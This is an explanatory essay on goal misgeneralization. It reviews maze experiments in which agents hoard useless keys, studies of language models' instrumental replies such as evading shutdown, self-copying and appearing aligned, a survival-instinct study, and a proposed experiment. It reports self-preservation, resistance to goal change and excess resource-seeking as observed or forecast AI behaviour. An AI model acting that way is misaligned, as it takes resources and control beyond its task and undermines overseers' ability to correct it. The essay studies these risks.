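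The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The agent trained for 200 million steps, on 100,000 different mazes at the experiments' default setting. Langosco and colleagues then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys could open nothing. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. This delayed its reward, but with a discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour reduces the value of a chest by only about 5%.

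The reward in these mazes is bounded because the agent can earn at most one reward per chest. The agent kept collecting keys even after more keys could no longer add to its reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys became the target partly because the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, so it gets more frequent feedback from keys.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much training in mazes with plentiful keys prevents this. Their key-scarce mazes had three keys and ten chests, and their key-rich mazes had ten keys and three chests. They varied the share of key-rich mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents on only one kind. With standard training, the agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the mazes were key-rich. In CoinRun, a game in which Langosco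 and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that rare counterexamples may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose the reward for a level lies between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour in only a share $\alpha$ of levels. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, the wrong goal can remain whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. An over-collecting agent still opens chests, so it loses much less than 1 per maze. This may be why the keys needed more counterexamples than the coin.

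They also tried training methods that favor the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. One of these methods, when given the exact best score for each maze, prevented misgeneralization at every nonzero share they tested. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse on keys and chests than standard training. Agents rarely open all the chests in a key-rich maze by luck, so the estimates for those mazes are too low and the method overlooks them.

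These experiments support the claim that an agent can come to pursue a resource for its own sake and keep pursuing it after it stops being useful. They don't show that this drive is unbounded, because the agent could only collect keys that were already in the maze. The agent also had just one goal, so the experiments don't test whether training on many goals makes the effect stronger.

The agent may not have had a motive to own keys. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures of keys it already had. "Move towards anything that looks like a key" therefore fits this behaviour better than "have as many keys as possible". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other descriptions can fit their agents' behaviour, and say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

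Abundance in training, like scarcity, can cause overshoot. Thorstad describes an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful. Because it never needed to leave any standing during training, it learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and it then deforested new environments.

### Motives narrower than the reward

An agent can also learn to pursue less than its reward would justify. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner and missed the reward. Similarly, a robot arm that trains with the same gripper in every episode has no chance to learn that the choice of gripper matters. If an engineer later leaves a better gripper on the table, the arm may ignore it, even if using it would double the reward.

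Some variation in training can widen such a motive beyond the situations the agent has seen. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the trained agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. But in the cheese maze, the agent still relied on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. So it is hard to predict how much a designer would have to vary an arm's tools before the arm learned to look for better ones.

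The motive may also stay narrow because the policy takes the goal as an input. If the policy has learned to act on that input, a sentence such as "fetch three batteries" can both start and stop the gathering. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (*Goal Encoding in LLMs*, 2026) found a mechanism of this kind in a language model that writes code. It involves attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current word. When the model was given prompts that each listed two to four programming tasks, the output of 122 of these heads represented the next task. When the researchers copied this output into the model's processing of a program in a different language, the model wrote code for the same task in that program in up to 96% of cases.

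This type of language model can't carry an internal state forward over a long stretch of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with the work done so far, and does what remains. When they changed what its attention heads read partway through a task, the model switched to a different task. An agent that works this way could check at every step where it is supposed to stop. But the experiments used short coding tasks with explicit instructions, so they don't show what happens when the instructions conflict with a habit from training.

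### Goals that reach beyond the training tasks

Ngo and colleagues are most concerned about broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. "Keep every block in its place from now on" is a much broader goal than "Put this block on that square within 50 steps", and leaves far more time for an extra battery or a faster processor to be useful. They note that an agent sent to fetch coffee has an instrumental reason to survive, but only until it has fetched the coffee.

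They describe several ways that training could produce such goals:

- The training data could itself be very broad.
- Developers could train a policy on tasks that take a long time or allow many strategies, such as scientific research or running a large organisation.
- The policy could learn a general concept and apply it outside its training tasks. For example, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French.
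- An unrestricted goal could be simpler to represent than a restricted one. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", and training tends to favour simple solutions.

Ngo and colleagues think the most likely source of motives broader than the reward is a policy that generalizes beyond the tasks used to fine-tune it. The CURIOUS arm could generalize only from cubes and target positions. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text about long-term plans, so its motives could be broader than the goal space it is later trained on. This part of their argument is a forecast, and they say it remains an open question how far current networks plan towards goals they represent internally.

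A motive that extends beyond one episode can favour an upgrade that would not be worthwhile within a single episode. The 50-step upgrade, for example, lowers an agent's total over one 200-step episode but raises it over two, provided the upgrade survives the reset between them. Training that scores each episode separately discourages the upgrade, so a motive that favours it would have to come from elsewhere. Anders suggests in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* that such a motive could come from the text a language model first trains on. That text usually refers to an AI by a single name, so early in reinforcement learning a model might pursue reward for every copy that shares its weights. Anders does not measure how often this happens.

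### Instrumental behaviour in trained language models

Alparslan and colleagues found that the share of instrumental replies from OLMo-3-7B-Think rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell well below its starting level. In a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the share also fell overall, from 35.5% before preference tuning to 22.4% at the end, though these results are preliminary. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers may narrow a model's behaviour to the patterns of reasoning that the checker rewards. If so, the model would have learned a narrower motive than the one it started with.

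The size of the drop depends on the measure. A judge model scored each of the smaller model's replies from 0 to 1, and a reply counted as instrumental if it scored at least 0.5. The share of instrumental replies fell by about half, but the average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224. The test covered six kinds of behaviour by a model: evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Hacking and copying can bring an agent more compute, but none of the six is simply gathering more resources than a task needs.

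Preference tuning, which trains a model on people's or other models' choices between replies, had the opposite effect. After it, 18 of the 76 prompts began to draw instrumental replies and eight stopped doing so. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 13, so this is weak evidence on its own. Ngo and colleagues cite a similar earlier result, in which larger models and models with more training on human feedback expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. Both studies looked at what the models wrote rather than how they acted.

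*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the language model GPT-OSS-20B acted in small grid mazes, where it had to reach a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. With the door removed, the key was useless. The model still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of the moves that took it off the shortest path, 75% went towards the key.

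In another maze, two equally short paths led to the square, and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the square in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key, but this difference of about four runs in 100 could be chance. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association.

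A wrong move doesn't necessarily mean the model has a different goal. Arghal and colleagues also reconstructed the model's internal map of ordinary mazes that had no key. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this map. Many errors therefore came from the model heading for the correct square using an inaccurate map.

### Whether broad training prevents the error

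Thorstad accepts that goals may misgeneralize to some degree, but expects this to happen less as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He thinks a simple game agent might well collect keys and ignore chests, but a system trained on text covering nearly all human knowledge is unlikely to. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, it replied that hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive. He adds that no known example of misgeneralization comes close to the degree needed to disempower humanity.

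The coin and chest experiments support part of this, since both agents improved once their training included enough of the relevant variation. But Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on diverse, program-generated levels, and the agents still learned the wrong goal because the coin was always at the end of the level. Broader training helps only if it includes cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different actions.

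The 17% of runs with a useless key also count against Thorstad's reply. GPT-OSS-20B learned from a wide range of text and could presumably explain why the key was pointless, as GPT-4o did, but a model can still make a mistake that it can explain. Broad training may even have caused the error, if the model learned from that text to associate keys with progress.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports a stronger effect. Language models in a simulated world with energy sources all behaved as if they were trying to survive, without being given that objective. Some put their own survival first, some gave up resources for the group, and others focused on reproduction. The paper attributes this to training text full of human reasoning about survival. That is plausible, but the models may have inferred the objective from the setting, because a world with energy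 to collect resembles many games in which survival is the aim.

None of this contradicts Thorstad's claim about degree. A model that takes a useless key in one run out of six and then goes to the right square acquires far less than an agent that never stops acquiring.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how scarce keys were, but their agent had one fixed goal. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model its goal in the prompt, but didn't control what it had already learned about keys. A better test would train agents from scratch in the same mazes and give them a different goal in each episode, such as "open one chest" (which needs one key), "open three chests" (three keys) or "reach the marked square" (no keys).

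Researchers could train one group of agents with keys always scarce, a second with a supply that varies from zero to 20, and a third that starts each episode already holding the keys it needs. They could then test all three groups in mazes with 20 keys, each placed off the shortest path so that picking it up takes a deliberate detour.

| Keys in training | If the goal given as input governs behaviour | If gathering has become a motive of its own |
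|---|---|---|
| Always scarce | As many keys as the goal needs | Nearly all 20, even for "reach the marked square" |
| Supply varies | As many keys as the goal needs | Fewer extra keys, the more often training included plenty |
| Handed out at the start | None, unless the agent works out that it needs them | None |

The third group would also test for motives narrower than the reward. If its agents left the chests closed when they had to fetch their own keys, they would be missing reward they could have earned. The researchers would need to check separately that these agents could find their way to a key when told to, since otherwise the failure might only show a lack of skill.

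A further test would raise the supply to 200 keys in a larger maze and give the agents more time. If an agent that took 20 keys now took all 200, its gathering would have no limit within the range tested, even though the reward stops rising once three chests are open. If it stopped at around 30, its learned motive would have a limit that the reward doesn't specify.
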